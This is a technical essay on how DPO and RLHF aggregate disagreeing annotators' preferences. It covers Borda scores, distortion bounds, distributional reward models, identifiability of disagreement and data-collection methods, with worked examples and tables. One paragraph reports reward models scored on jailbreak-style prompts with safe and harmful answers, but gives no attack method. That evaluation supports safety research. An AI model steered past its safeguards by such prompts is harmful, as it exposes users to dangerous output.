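The Borda order would match the order of average rewards if the chance of choosing a response rose linearly with its lead in reward. If that chance were ½ + c × lead, for some positive constant c, then averaging over people and alternatives would give A a Borda score of ½ + c × (A's average reward − the alternatives' average reward). The response with the highest average reward would therefore always win.

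The logistic function is curved. A lead of three points already gives 95%, and doubling it to six adds less than five percentage points. However much someone cares about an answer, their label can count for little more than one full vote. In symbols, with r_u for the rewards of person u,

average over u of σ( r_u(A) − r_u(B) ) ≠ σ( average over u of [ r_u(A) − r_u(B) ] )

Pooled labels measure the left-hand side, but DPO would need the right-hand side to learn the average reward. The two sides are close if people largely agree. They are also close if all the leads are small, because the logistic curve is nearly straight in the middle.

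Siththaranjan and colleagues analyse the extreme case, in which people always pick the response they value more, so strength of preference has no effect on the labels. In their example, a chatbot advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Leaving it out benefits these customers slightly but seriously harms the students who need it. Training on the pooled labels nevertheless makes the chatbot mention the grant less.

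The problem does not arise in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, the Borda order matches the order by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition fits careless labelling better than contested questions, where some answers divide people sharply and others hardly at all. They also construct a case in which the learned ranking differs from the ranking by average utility even though most people prefer the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

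### Short, medium and long summaries

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of reader. Type A strongly prefers long summaries, type B strongly prefers short ones, and type C slightly prefers medium ones. The last two rows of the table are for a reference model that writes each length equally often, with β = 0.1.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
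| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Borda score | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.499 |
| Output of DPO | 32% | 36% | 32% |
| Output of the welfare-maximising policy | 49% | 2% | 49% |

When the choice is between medium and short, types A and C each give medium a reward one point higher and choose it 73% of the time. Type B gives short a reward three points higher and chooses medium 5% of the time. The average is 50.3%, a tiny majority for medium. A single person with the average rewards would put medium a third of a point below short and choose it only 41.7% of the time. The results are the same for medium against long, and short against long is an even split. Each length's Borda score in the table is the average of its win rates, counting half a win against itself.

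DPO turns the 50.3% into a gap of 0.013 in implied rewards. Dividing this gap by β and exponentiating makes medium 1.14 times as likely as each of the others, giving it a 36% share. The welfare-maximising policy uses the average rewards with the same β and reference model. Medium's average reward is a third of a point lower than each of the others', so medium is 1/28 as likely as each of them and has a 1.8% share.

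At this β, DPO's output has a modestly lower average reward than the welfare-maximising policy, 1.21 against 1.33. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range of β. At 0.01, DPO would choose medium 64% of the time. As β approaches zero, that share would approach 100% and the average reward would approach 1.

Medium wins by only 0.3 percentage points. Developers would need about 25,000 labels on one pair just to shrink the standard error to the size of that margin, so in a real dataset chance could easily decide which length comes first. The more robust finding is that DPO rates the three lengths as nearly equal, even though two of them have average rewards a third higher than the other.

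Such close contests also give annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. This is a known weakness of Borda elections, and Siththaranjan and colleagues expect it in preference learning too. Type A readers choose long over medium 95% of the time. If they marked long as better every time, its Borda score would rise to 0.504, medium's would fall to 0.497, and long, their favourite, would win.

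### How the choice of comparisons changes the winner

Since the Borda score averages over alternatives, it depends on which alternatives annotators saw. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator. The first type gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second type gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5 against 4.5 for the first response and 4 for the third. It also beats the first response in a direct comparison, by 50.2% to 49.8%.

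If the third response makes up 2% of the responses sampled for comparison, the second has the highest implied reward. At 4%, the first does. Neither type likes the third response best, but the first beats it more often than the second does, and at 4% these extra wins raise the first's implied reward above the second's. Even unlimited labels would not remove this effect.

At 4% the two leading responses are nearly tied, so the flip barely changes the model's output. The effect is much larger when developers sample all three responses equally often. At β = 0.1, with a uniform reference model, DPO would make the first response about twice as likely as the second, while the welfare-maximising policy would make the second about 150 times as likely as the first.

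The winner also depends on how consistently people choose. If the annotators in this example had the same rewards but chose less consistently, as if every lead were half as large, the second response would win even with equal sampling. Less consistent choices lie on the straighter part of the logistic curve, where the average choice follows the average reward more closely.

Shirali and colleagues used Pew Research Center surveys to test whether real opinions behave this way. One question asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to seriously consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated a reward for each answer among people who lean Republican (45%), people who lean Democratic (48%) and the rest (7%). The third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not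 at all likely" had the highest average reward. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

Sampling the answers unevenly could change the Borda ranking for 306 of 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys, and the top answer for 136. The ranking was stable for the other four-fifths of questions. The survey answers describe people's own views and plans, and the rewards are estimates for whole groups. The figures therefore show how the voting arithmetic works on realistic splits of opinion, but don't measure what people want a chatbot to say.

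### A reward model that records disagreement

A single score per response hides whether people agreed about it. Distributional preference learning, the method that gives the paper by Siththaranjan and colleagues its title, makes the reward model output a range of scores. In one version, each response gets a mean μ and a standard deviation τ, and the predicted chance that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(τ_A² + τ_B²) )

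where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. A response that some people love and others hate should receive a wide range in either version.

The method also calculates r² for a whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that the text of the responses accounts for, with the rest coming from hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's preference data, in which annotators judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. In the first version of the method, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 for the harmlessness pairs. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the two halves without labelling which criterion each pair was judged on.

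The reward models were tested on prompts designed to get a chatbot past its safeguards, each with one safe and one harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer higher for 4% of the prompts, one trained only on helpfulness for 52%, and one trained on the merged data for 25%. A distributional model reduced that 25% to 13% when it judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of scores. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. The improvement came from using the bottom of the range, since the same model did worse than the ordinary one (32%) when it used the mean.

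These tests scored ready-made answers and did not train a chatbot. Pessimism is itself a rule for settling disagreement, because it favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes. That works well for harmful requests, but it could favour evasive answers to political questions.

### How much average welfare the rule can lose

The examples so far show that DPO can miss the best response. To measure how much welfare this can lose, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adapt distortion, a measure from voting theory, in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. A method's distortion is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare the method reaches, for the population where this ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 2 always reaches at least half of the best achievable average.

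Gölz and colleagues put each person's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and assume that the chance of a person choosing x over y is σ(k × [u(x) − u(y)]). The constant k is choice sharpness, a property of people. They write it as β, but it is unrelated to the β in DPO, which is a training setting. If people choose a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, k is about 4.6.

Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose 19% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. At k = 4.6, the intensity of the minority and the size of the majority balance, so that every response wins half of its comparisons. The labels look like coin flips. With one comparison per person, no method can pick out the special response, although its average utility is 0.19 and that of the others is 0.08. Gölz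 and colleagues prove that the worst case of this kind gives a distortion of

(k / 2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is 2.34 at k = 4.6 and about k/2 when k is large. The same floor applies with several comparisons per person, provided the method seldom picks a response that loses to every other.

Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, reaches this floor exactly. It treats training as a game between two language models, in which each is trained to write responses that people prefer to the other's. The solution is a model that no permitted rival beats in more than half of the comparisons. Voting theorists call the same idea maximal lotteries. It handles cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, by giving each of the three some probability.

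| | No limit on distance from the reference model | With a limit on the KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DPO and RLHF | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially with k; no upper limit for some ways of pairing responses |
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| Floor for any method, one comparison per person | About k/2 | About k/2 |

The bound for Nash learning comes from comparing the learned model with the model that has the best average welfare, against which it wins at least half the time. Over the relevant range, the logistic curve lies between two straight lines. The ratio of their slopes, which is the formula above, limits how far the learned model's welfare can fall below the best model's while it still wins half the time. For the Borda winner, Gölz and colleagues have to apply this step twice, which squares the bound. At k = 4.6, the Borda winner could in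 principle be up to 5.5 times worse than the best response.

The exponential result for DPO needs a limit on how far the model may move. A small version of their construction has three responses and k = 4.6:

- 3.5% of people value b at 1 and the others at 0.
- 96.5% value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0.

Response a has an average utility of 0.21, six times that of b, and 71% of people would choose a over b. But suppose nearly all the comparisons in the data are against c. Then b beats c 4.4% of the time and a beats c 4.3% of the time, so the fitted score of b is slightly higher. If the reference model almost never writes c, the KL limit keeps c rare in the trained model too, and training shifts probability from a to b. With larger k, the minority can be much smaller and the loss much greater.

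These conditions are demanding. The fitted scores differ so little that DPO with β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities for a and b would make b only 1.3 times as likely as a, so the full loss appears only at a far smaller β. The construction also requires comparisons that look very different from the model's own output, which can happen when developers reuse preference pairs written by other models. For pairs sampled from the reference model, Gölz and colleagues know of no exponential loss and leave open whether it can occur.

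Results about distortion depend heavily on their assumptions. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that with no assumptions about utilities, every voting rule that doesn't use chance has unlimited distortion, and with many voters the best rule is to pick a winner at random. Gölz and colleagues see such odd recommendations as a weakness of the older form of the measure. They assume that people choose with logistic probabilities, which makes the bounds finite because the frequency of choices then carries some information about the strength of preferences.

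Nash learning has a better guarantee, but it doesn't do better in every case. In the summary example, medium summaries beat both short and long ones in 50.3% of comparisons, so a model trained with Nash learning and no KL limit would always write medium summaries and reach an average reward of 1. DPO with β near zero gives the same result.

A model can also do well on average while causing a large loss for one group, as Gölz and colleagues acknowledge. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines how such losses arise for particular participants and groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) investigates whether one model can offer the best guarantee to many overlapping groups at once.

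### When DPO and RLHF differ

The bounds cover both DPO and RLHF because the two methods have the same ideal model, even in a divided population, as long as the best-fitting rewards are finite. To reach the same result in practice, they must also use the same labels and penalty constant, training must reach the minimum, and the models must be able to represent any set of scores and probabilities.

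Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the last requirement. They assume one true reward for everyone, unlimited data and perfect training. If the language model is too limited to represent the ideal policy but the reward model can represent the true reward, RLHF does at least as well as DPO, because it learns the true reward first and then finds the best policy the language model can represent. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as RLHF, because it doesn't use a separate reward model. If both models are too limited, the two methods perform equally well when the models can express the same rewards. Otherwise, either method can do better.

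RLHF tends to do better than DPO when data are limited. A reward model gives one number to a finished text. A DPO model has to encode, at every token, how promising each continuation is, which depends on both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which only a few of many features affect the reward. The reward model's error depends mainly on the number of features that affect the reward, while DPO's depends on the total number.

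They tested both parts of the theory with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model on safety preferences. When they froze the first half of the language model's layers and supplied a perfect reward model, RLHF outperformed DPO. When they trained the whole language model but restricted the reward model, DPO outperformed RLHF. With 1,000 to 9,000 training pairs, reward models learned the preferences more accurately than DPO did, and their advantage was larger when there were fewer pairs.

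A divided population has no single true reward, so fitting pooled labels more accurately only brings a model closer to the Borda order. In a rare comparison under disagreement, Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's data with three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and trained Llama-3-8B on the anonymous labels. The reward model matched the average reward's ranking on 89.6% of test pairs, and DPO matched it on 67.4%. Both used the same labels and, in theory, the same voting rule, so the rule cannot explain most of DPO's errors here.

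A limited reward model can also depart from the Borda ranking in ways that contradict a unanimous preference. If every person values A above B, A is more likely than B to beat any given alternative, so it has a higher Borda score and an unrestricted fit ranks it higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a result by Ge and colleagues showing that when a reward model scores a response by a weighted sum of its features, fitting the weights with the Bradley–Terry loss can rank B above A even when every voter prefers A.

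### Whether the Borda rule is a bad one

DPO's voting rule, the Borda count, can be defended. It respects unanimity when the scores are unrestricted, and it favours answers that many people find acceptable. A standard complaint is that it can pass over a response that beats every other one head to head. Suppose A beats both B and C by 51% to 49%, while B beats C by 90% to 10%. B has the higher Borda score because large margins can outweigh narrow wins, as *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains. Many people would call B the better choice.

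The complaint formally no longer applies when each pair has only one label. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF then agrees with pairwise majorities and picks any response that beats all others. Such a response has the highest possible Borda score because it wins every comparison. But the "majority" on each pair is then a single annotator, so the result does little to address concerns about how a population is represented.

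Limiting the weight of strong preferences also has a drawback and a benefit. Shirali and colleagues imagine that 90% of people slightly prefer one response (a reward of 1 against 0.5), while 10% find it offensive (−10 against 0.5). The average reward favours the inoffensive response, but pooled choices favour the offensive one by 56% to 44%. DPO at β = 0.1 would produce the offensive response 92% of the time if the two responses started out equally likely. Here the Borda rule fails a minority with a serious objection. Yet Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be quite dangerous to cater to whoever has the most extreme preferences, and the Borda rule prevents this by capping each person's influence.

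The criticisms based on lost welfare all depend on average welfare being the right goal. Shirali and colleagues argue for this goal based on what people's choices can reveal. In the Bradley–Terry model, choices depend only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward for one type of person has no observable effect. They prove that, under mild conditions, if a formula combines the types' rewards for each response and its ranking of responses doesn't depend on these constants, the formula must be a weighted sum, possibly plus a constant. Treating people equally then suggests using the plain average.

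This excludes the rule that Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) propose in *MaxMin-RLHF*, which protects the worst-served group. They appeal to the egalitarian principle that a society should maximise the welfare of its worst-off members. Their objective is to choose the model π that maximises

(lowest average reward of any group under π) − β × (KL divergence of π from the reference model)

Their case against a single reward model rests on a theorem about the alignment gap, which is the amount a group loses compared with a model trained for that group alone. They prove a lower bound on this gap that grows with how distinctive the group's preferences are and with 1 minus its share of the population, so the bound only doubles as a group shrinks from half the population to almost nothing. Whenever two groups have different ideal models, any single model, including one trained with the max-min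 objective, leaves at least one of them with a gap. The theorem shows that a single model can leave minorities worse off, but the choice of max-min over averaging rests on the egalitarian principle.

The summary example illustrates Shirali's objection. With the rewards in the table and no KL penalty, the max-min rule always chooses medium, which gives every type a reward of 1. Adding 2 to all of type C's rewards does not change C's choices, but the max-min rule then splits its output between short and long, which gives every type a reward of 2. A developer cannot tell from the labels which set of rewards is true. Ranking the lengths by average reward gives the same order in both cases.

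Some rules that protect the worst-served group avoid this objection. Regret, the measure in MinMax-DPO, is a difference between two rewards for the same group, so the unknown constant cancels. Shirali's theorem covers only formulas that rate a response using just the rewards for that response. In the summary example, minimising the largest regret gives an even split between short and long with either set of rewards. Developers can therefore put the worst-served group first without knowing the constants, but they still need to know which group gave which label.

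Averages have a similar problem with scale. A careful annotator with mild tastes and a careless one with strong tastes can make identical choices, and the Bradley–Terry model then assigns them identical rewards. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone has the same choice sharpness. Shirali and colleagues' theorem allows unequal weights but doesn't determine what they should be. They accept that the choice of rule is a social and political question, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

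## What anonymous choices cannot reveal

A better loss function can help with many of the problems described so far, but only up to a point, because very different populations can produce exactly the same labels. When that happens, no training method can determine from the labels alone which population produced them.

Suppose annotators compare two responses, A and B, and their labels split 50/50. The annotators may all be unsure, so that each would choose A one day and B another. They may form two equal camps with firm, opposite views. Or they may all be indifferent and have picked at random because the form required an answer. A developer would want to treat these cases differently. Firm camps are a reason to give each camp its own answer, but doing so would be pointless if nobody had a stable preference.

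### What a forced choice determines

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out exactly how much such labels leave open. They count a choice of A as +1, a choice of B as −1 and the absence of a preference as 0. Each annotator has an average answer m over many hypothetical repetitions of the same question. Someone who always chooses A has m = 1, and someone who is unsure or indifferent has m = 0. Three quantities describe the population:

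- The average direction μ is the mean of m across annotators.
- The persistent disagreement τ is the variance of m between annotators.
- The non-binary share α is how often annotators have no preference to report.

If annotators without a preference flip a fair coin when the form forces a choice, the share of labels for A is (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α are. The theorem is that anonymous forced choices determine μ and leave open every combination of τ and α for which

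α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

For a 70/30 split, μ is 0.4, and as many as 60% of the answers could be coin flips. Even if none are, persistent disagreement could be anywhere between 0 and 0.84. Only a unanimous vote removes this uncertainty. More labels of the same kind make the estimate of μ more precise but do not narrow the range for τ or α. If two populations have the same μ, any test that uses these labels to tell them apart is wrong at least half the time for one of them.

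The fair coin is a favourable assumption. If indifferent annotators tend to pick the response they see first, for example, even μ becomes unreliable.

### Asking twice and allowing abstention

The three populations are easy to tell apart if annotators answer the same question twice and may also decline to answer:

| | Everyone is unsure | Two firm camps | Everyone is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
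| Forced choices for A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two different annotators disagree | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| One annotator gives two different answers | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Annotators abstain when allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repeated questions reveal the persistent disagreement through a simple formula:

disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ / 2

Wavering makes annotators disagree with their own earlier answers as well as with each other, while stable differences between people only make them disagree with each other. In a 70/30 split, two different annotators disagree 42% of the time. If annotators contradict themselves 30% of the time when asked again, the gap between the two rates is 12 percentage points and τ is 0.24. If they never contradict themselves, τ is 0.84, the largest value possible for this split.

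Asking the same person a question again cannot separate people who are unsure from people who are indifferent, since both contradict themselves half the time. Letting people abstain measures α directly but cannot separate an unsure population from two firm camps. Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeating questions and allowing abstention together determine all three quantities.

They suggest collecting repeats and abstentions for a small part of the data. This could still take many labels, because their method estimates the quantities separately for each question. Their simulations used 512 ordinary labels per question and up to 64 of each of the other two kinds. Most preference datasets have one label per pair, so developers would have to pool similar questions.

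These simulations use only synthetic data, built from the same constructions as the proofs. They confirm that the estimates work when annotators behave as the model assumes. One assumption is that a person's two answers are independent once that person's stable views are accounted for. People who pick at random and later repeat the answer they remember would violate this assumption, and a population of them would look like two groups with firm, opposing views.

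Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that widely used preference datasets rarely include repeat ratings of the same output by the same person. They found some in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot responses. One annotator had rated the same exchange, "Hello" followed by a standard greeting, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also cite survey research in which adding a "don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers.

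Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can miss a misunderstanding. One annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative, while another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each answers consistently, so their disagreement adds to τ, even though clearer instructions might remove it. Saravanan and colleagues likewise do not claim that all persistent disagreement comes from differences in values.

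### Finding hidden groups

A developer can know that stable camps exist without knowing what they disagree about. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that a single two-way comparison per person reveals little about this. They assume that a person's reward for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style. If half the population has one set of weights and the other half has exactly the opposite set, choices between any two responses split 50/50, whichever features the camps care about. The developer therefore cannot tell from the labels whether the camps disagree about length, tone or politics.

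Choices among three responses can distinguish divided readers from indifferent ones. Suppose half of all readers value a long summary two points above a medium one and a medium one two points above a short one, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Every two-way comparison splits evenly. But when readers choose the best of all three, only 12% pick medium, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. If the steps were one point instead of two, 24% would pick medium, so the share who pick medium also shows how far apart the two groups are.

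Chidambaram and colleagues build on a 2012 econometrics theorem by Jeremy Fox and others. With unlimited people, one choice per person among three or more options is enough to identify the whole distribution of weights, provided four conditions hold. The features must vary enough, the options people see must not depend on their preferences, extreme weights must be rare enough, and choices must follow the multi-option version of the Bradley–Terry model. The last condition is a strong assumption that Saravanan and colleagues' theorem does not need.

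Asking each person to make many two-way comparisons would also work, but the number needed grows with the number of features. A realistic reward model would require too many questions per person to be practical.

To find the groups in practice, Chidambaram and colleagues combine DPO with expectation–maximisation (EM), a standard way of fitting models when group membership is hidden. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, needs to know which labels came from the same annotator but not which group the annotator belongs to. It works as follows:

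1. Choose a number of types and make one copy of the SFT model for each. A rough clustering of annotators gives the copies different starting points.
2. For each annotator and type, multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the probability that its model gives to each of the annotator's choices. Rescale the results to add up to one. They are the annotator's probabilities of belonging to each type.
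3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Train each type's model with DPO on everyone's labels, weighting each annotator's labels by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. The experiments used five rounds.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and an annotator makes choices that each have a probability of 70% under the first type's model and 40% under the second's. After one such choice, the annotator has a 64% chance of belonging to the first type, and after three, 84%. With only a few labels per annotator, it can therefore remain unclear who belongs to which type.

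EM-DPO produces several models, but a developer may need one model for users whose type is unknown. Chidambaram and colleagues combine them by minimising the largest regret of any type, the rule behind the MinMax-DPO mentioned earlier. They measure regret with implied rewards, so they need no separate reward model:

regret of type k = average of r_k over responses from type k's own model − average of r_k over responses from the shared model, where r_k is the implied reward of type k's own model

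The full objective adds a KL penalty. Optimising it directly would require generating new responses throughout training and scoring them with every type's model. A version that needs less computation alternates between training the shared model for a few batches with weighted DPO and recalculating the regrets. Types with high regret get more weight in the next round. Another version trains no new model. It calculates how often each existing model should answer to minimise the largest regret.

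Chidambaram and colleagues tested the method on Mistral 7B with simulated annotators. In one experiment, each annotator made a single choice based on one of three invented personalities, two of which were exact opposites. As the theory predicts, three-way choices raised the accuracy of EM-DPO for the two opposites, from 52% to 58% for one and from 55% to 58% for the other. Accuracy for the third personality fell from 65% to 63%. Models trained with the true personality labels reached 71% to 77%, so most of the accuracy gap remained.

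The second experiment simulated people from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan using international polling data, with 32 questions each. EM-DPO was more accurate than ordinary DPO for Britain and Pakistan and less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. The differences were at most three percentage points. The min-max rule reduced the largest regret from 3.18 under ordinary DPO to 1.73 in this experiment, and from 4.14 to 3.44 in the personality experiment. These regrets are based on the groups and rewards that EM-DPO itself inferred, so they would be misleading if the grouping were wrong.

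### Recovering the average preference

A developer who wants a single model with the highest average welfare might not need to find the groups, only to know which response has the higher average reward. Anonymous choices do not generally reveal that either. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people prefer A by one point and 30% prefer B by three or more. If the 30% prefer B by exactly three points, A receives 52.6% of the labels, although B's average reward is 0.2 points higher. The labels would look the same if everyone preferred A by a tenth of a point. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two types of people, no method can in general learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous data.

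Aouad and colleagues get around this by assuming that people's departures from the average reward are symmetric, so that for every group that values A more than average, an equally large group values it less by the same amount. The majority then always favours whichever response in a pair has the higher average reward. Their sign estimator follows these majorities because it replaces the logistic loss with one that counts only how many labels the model's ranking matches. In a simulation with personas modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%, even though the personas did not have to satisfy the symmetry assumption. It would still fail in the 70/30 example, where the minority feels more strongly than the majority.

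#### Two labels from the same person

Shirali and colleagues instead ask what developers could do with more information about annotators. With two labels from the same person, they can correct DPO approximately. Let h be the gap between the implied rewards of two responses. DPO predicts that a proportion σ(h) of people prefer the first response, as if everyone had the average reward. The corrected prediction is

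σ(h) + (c / 2) · σ″(h) · V

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function, V is the variance between people in how much more they value the first response, and c sets the strength of the correction. Ordinary DPO has c = 0.

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no standard training method can estimate V from anonymous data. To solve this, they train a second model on linked labels to predict how likely one person is to prefer the first response in both of two comparisons. Applying this model to the same comparison twice gives the variance in people's choice probabilities, which is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' τ. Nobody has to judge the same comparison twice, as long as the model generalises well from pairs of different comparisons.

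The theory suggests c = 1, but larger values worked better in the simulation with 40 responses arranged in a circle. The earlier example with three types of reader helps to explain why. Medium summaries have an average reward a third of a point below short ones, but ordinary DPO puts them 0.013 ahead. If training starts from a gap of zero, the correction with c = 1 widens medium's lead to 0.022, while with c = 3 short moves ahead by 0.05. A strong enough correction can therefore fix the order, but a developer cannot tell from the labels alone how strong it needs to be.

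#### More answers from each person

Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many answers to the same question would be enough to rank options by average utility. They study leaderboards of language models, but the same mathematics applies to responses. If a person chooses A with probability p, the difference in reward is proportional to the log-odds, which can be written as an infinite sum:

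log( p / (1 − p) ) = [p − (1 − p)] + [p² − (1 − p)²] / 2 + [p³ − (1 − p)³] / 3 + …

The quantity p² is the chance that the person chooses A twice in a row, p³ the chance of three times, and so on. With d answers per person, a developer can estimate the first d terms and average them over the population. The second term equals half the first, so asking everyone twice does not change which response the estimate ranks higher. In the example where 30% of people prefer B by three points, the estimate wrongly ranks A higher when each person has answered fewer than eight times.

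In the worst case, the number of answers needed grows with the logarithm of 1 divided by the smallest gap in average utility, so each halving of the gap adds a roughly constant number of answers. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this worst-case growth rate, but the average number of answers can stay constant as the gap shrinks. In their method that needs the fewest answers on average, each person answers a random number of times, usually few, and the estimate weights the rarer long sequences more heavily. In one set of simulations, this method needed an average of between 1 and 2.24 answers per person.

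The method assumes that everyone has the same, known choice sharpness and that repeated answers are independent. The second assumption becomes less plausible with each repetition. Existing data also contain too few answers per person. An early release from Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

#### An answer from every type

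Shirali and colleagues also consider a much richer dataset, in which one person of every type judges each pair. They show that a modified DPO loss then leads to the policy with the best average reward, provided that training uses only the pairs on which all types agree. With n equally common types whose leads for A over B are Δ₁ to Δₙ, the Bradley–Terry model gives

(chance that all choose A) / (chance that all choose B) = exp(Δ₁ + … + Δₙ)

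The log-odds among unanimous panels are therefore n times the average lead. Multiplying the implied rewards by n inside the DPO loss makes the two match.

In the summary example, the three types of reader value the medium summary over the short one by 1, −3 and 1 points. A panel with one reader of each type is unanimous only 9.4% of the time, and the remaining panels are wasted. The unanimous panels correctly favour the short summary, choosing it in 73% of cases, although a narrow majority of all individual choices favours the medium one.

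Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that reliably leads to the best policy must discard every sample on which the types disagree. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give them. Developers would thus collect the most detailed information about disagreement but not use it in training. Unanimous panels also become rarer as the number of types grows. If each of ten types were evenly split on a question, about one panel in 500 would agree.

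When Shirali and colleagues used the unanimous-label loss in the Llama-3-8B experiment described earlier, DPO's agreement with the average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, and the reward model's rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To build the training data, they drew new choices from the three types for each pair until all three agreed. The comparison therefore shows the benefit of unanimous labels but doesn't account for the effort of collecting them.

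They get round the theorem by relabelling the preference pairs instead of training the language model directly on people's labels. Developers train a separate reward model for each type, average the rewards and use the average to choose the new labels. Ordinary DPO can then learn from these labels. The method uses contested samples because each one helps to train the reward model for the type of person who judged it. In the summary example, the new labels would favour short summaries over medium ones, as the average reward does. The method needs enough data to learn each type's rewards, and the computation and storage it needs grow with the number of types.

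### Whom to ask when human labels are limited

All these remedies require more from annotators, so developers with a fixed budget must decide whose answers to collect. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a setting in which a language model predicts each person's preferences from a profile and people correct a limited number of its predictions. The predictions are more accurate for some people than for others, so collecting corrections wherever they most improve average accuracy can leave certain people poorly represented.

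Their method, Welfare-Aware Preference Acquisition (WAPA), gives each person a score for how accurately the current labels represent that person's preferences. The priority of a new question is roughly proportional to

expected error removed × the person's weight × (the person's score + 0.5)^(ρ − 1)

Developers can raise the weights of people who matter most for an application. The setting ρ controls how much priority goes to people with low scores. At ρ = 1, they get no extra priority. At ρ = −5, someone with a score of 0.75 gets about 1.6 times the priority of someone with a score of 0.85.

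The true error is unknown before anyone answers, so WAPA estimates it from the predictions of three other language models. If the original model gives A a 90% chance and the others average 40%, the expected squared error is 0.49. If all four models give A a 50% chance, it is 0.25. WAPA picks the question with the highest estimated gain, updates that person's score and repeats. Ding and colleagues prove that this rule gives the best possible allocation for the estimated objective, though the estimates may be wrong.

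A simulation of the process used invented preferences for personas from four regions and obtained "human" labels for 20% of the comparisons. With extra priority for a target group and for poorly represented people, WAPA followed by DPO achieved 75% to 86% of the average improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought, compared with 50% to 59% for the best competing method. The trained models predicted each persona's preferences, so these results concern personalised models, not a single default answer for everyone.

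The settings strongly affected who benefited from data collection. With ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a target group that made up a tenth of the personas gave it more than a third of the data-collection budget and raised its score by 9 to 10 percentage points. The average score fell, as did the score of the worst-represented tenth. Lowering ρ to −5 helped the worst-represented tenth regain 1.2 to 1.5 points but somewhat reduced the target group's score.

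These differences nearly disappeared after training. Ding and colleagues compared four combinations of settings in two regions. For personas in the training data, each measure of how well the model predicted preferences varied by at most 0.13 points across the combinations. WAPA beat choosing questions at random by at least 0.37 points. Picking informative questions therefore helped the trained model more than changing whose answers had priority.

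WAPA also treats a single human label as the truth about that comparison and reduces its error to zero. Someone who would answer differently the next day then looks as well represented as someone with a firm view, and WAPA includes no repeat questions that could distinguish them.

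## How often annotators disagree, and why

Most preference datasets record only one judgement per pair, so they cannot show how often real labels split 70/30 or 50/50, like those in the previous sections. The fullest evidence comes from MultiPref (Allen Institute for AI) and HelpSteer2 (NVIDIA), two datasets in which several people judged every pair. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) published the individual judgements behind both datasets and studied where they conflict.

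### Rates and causes

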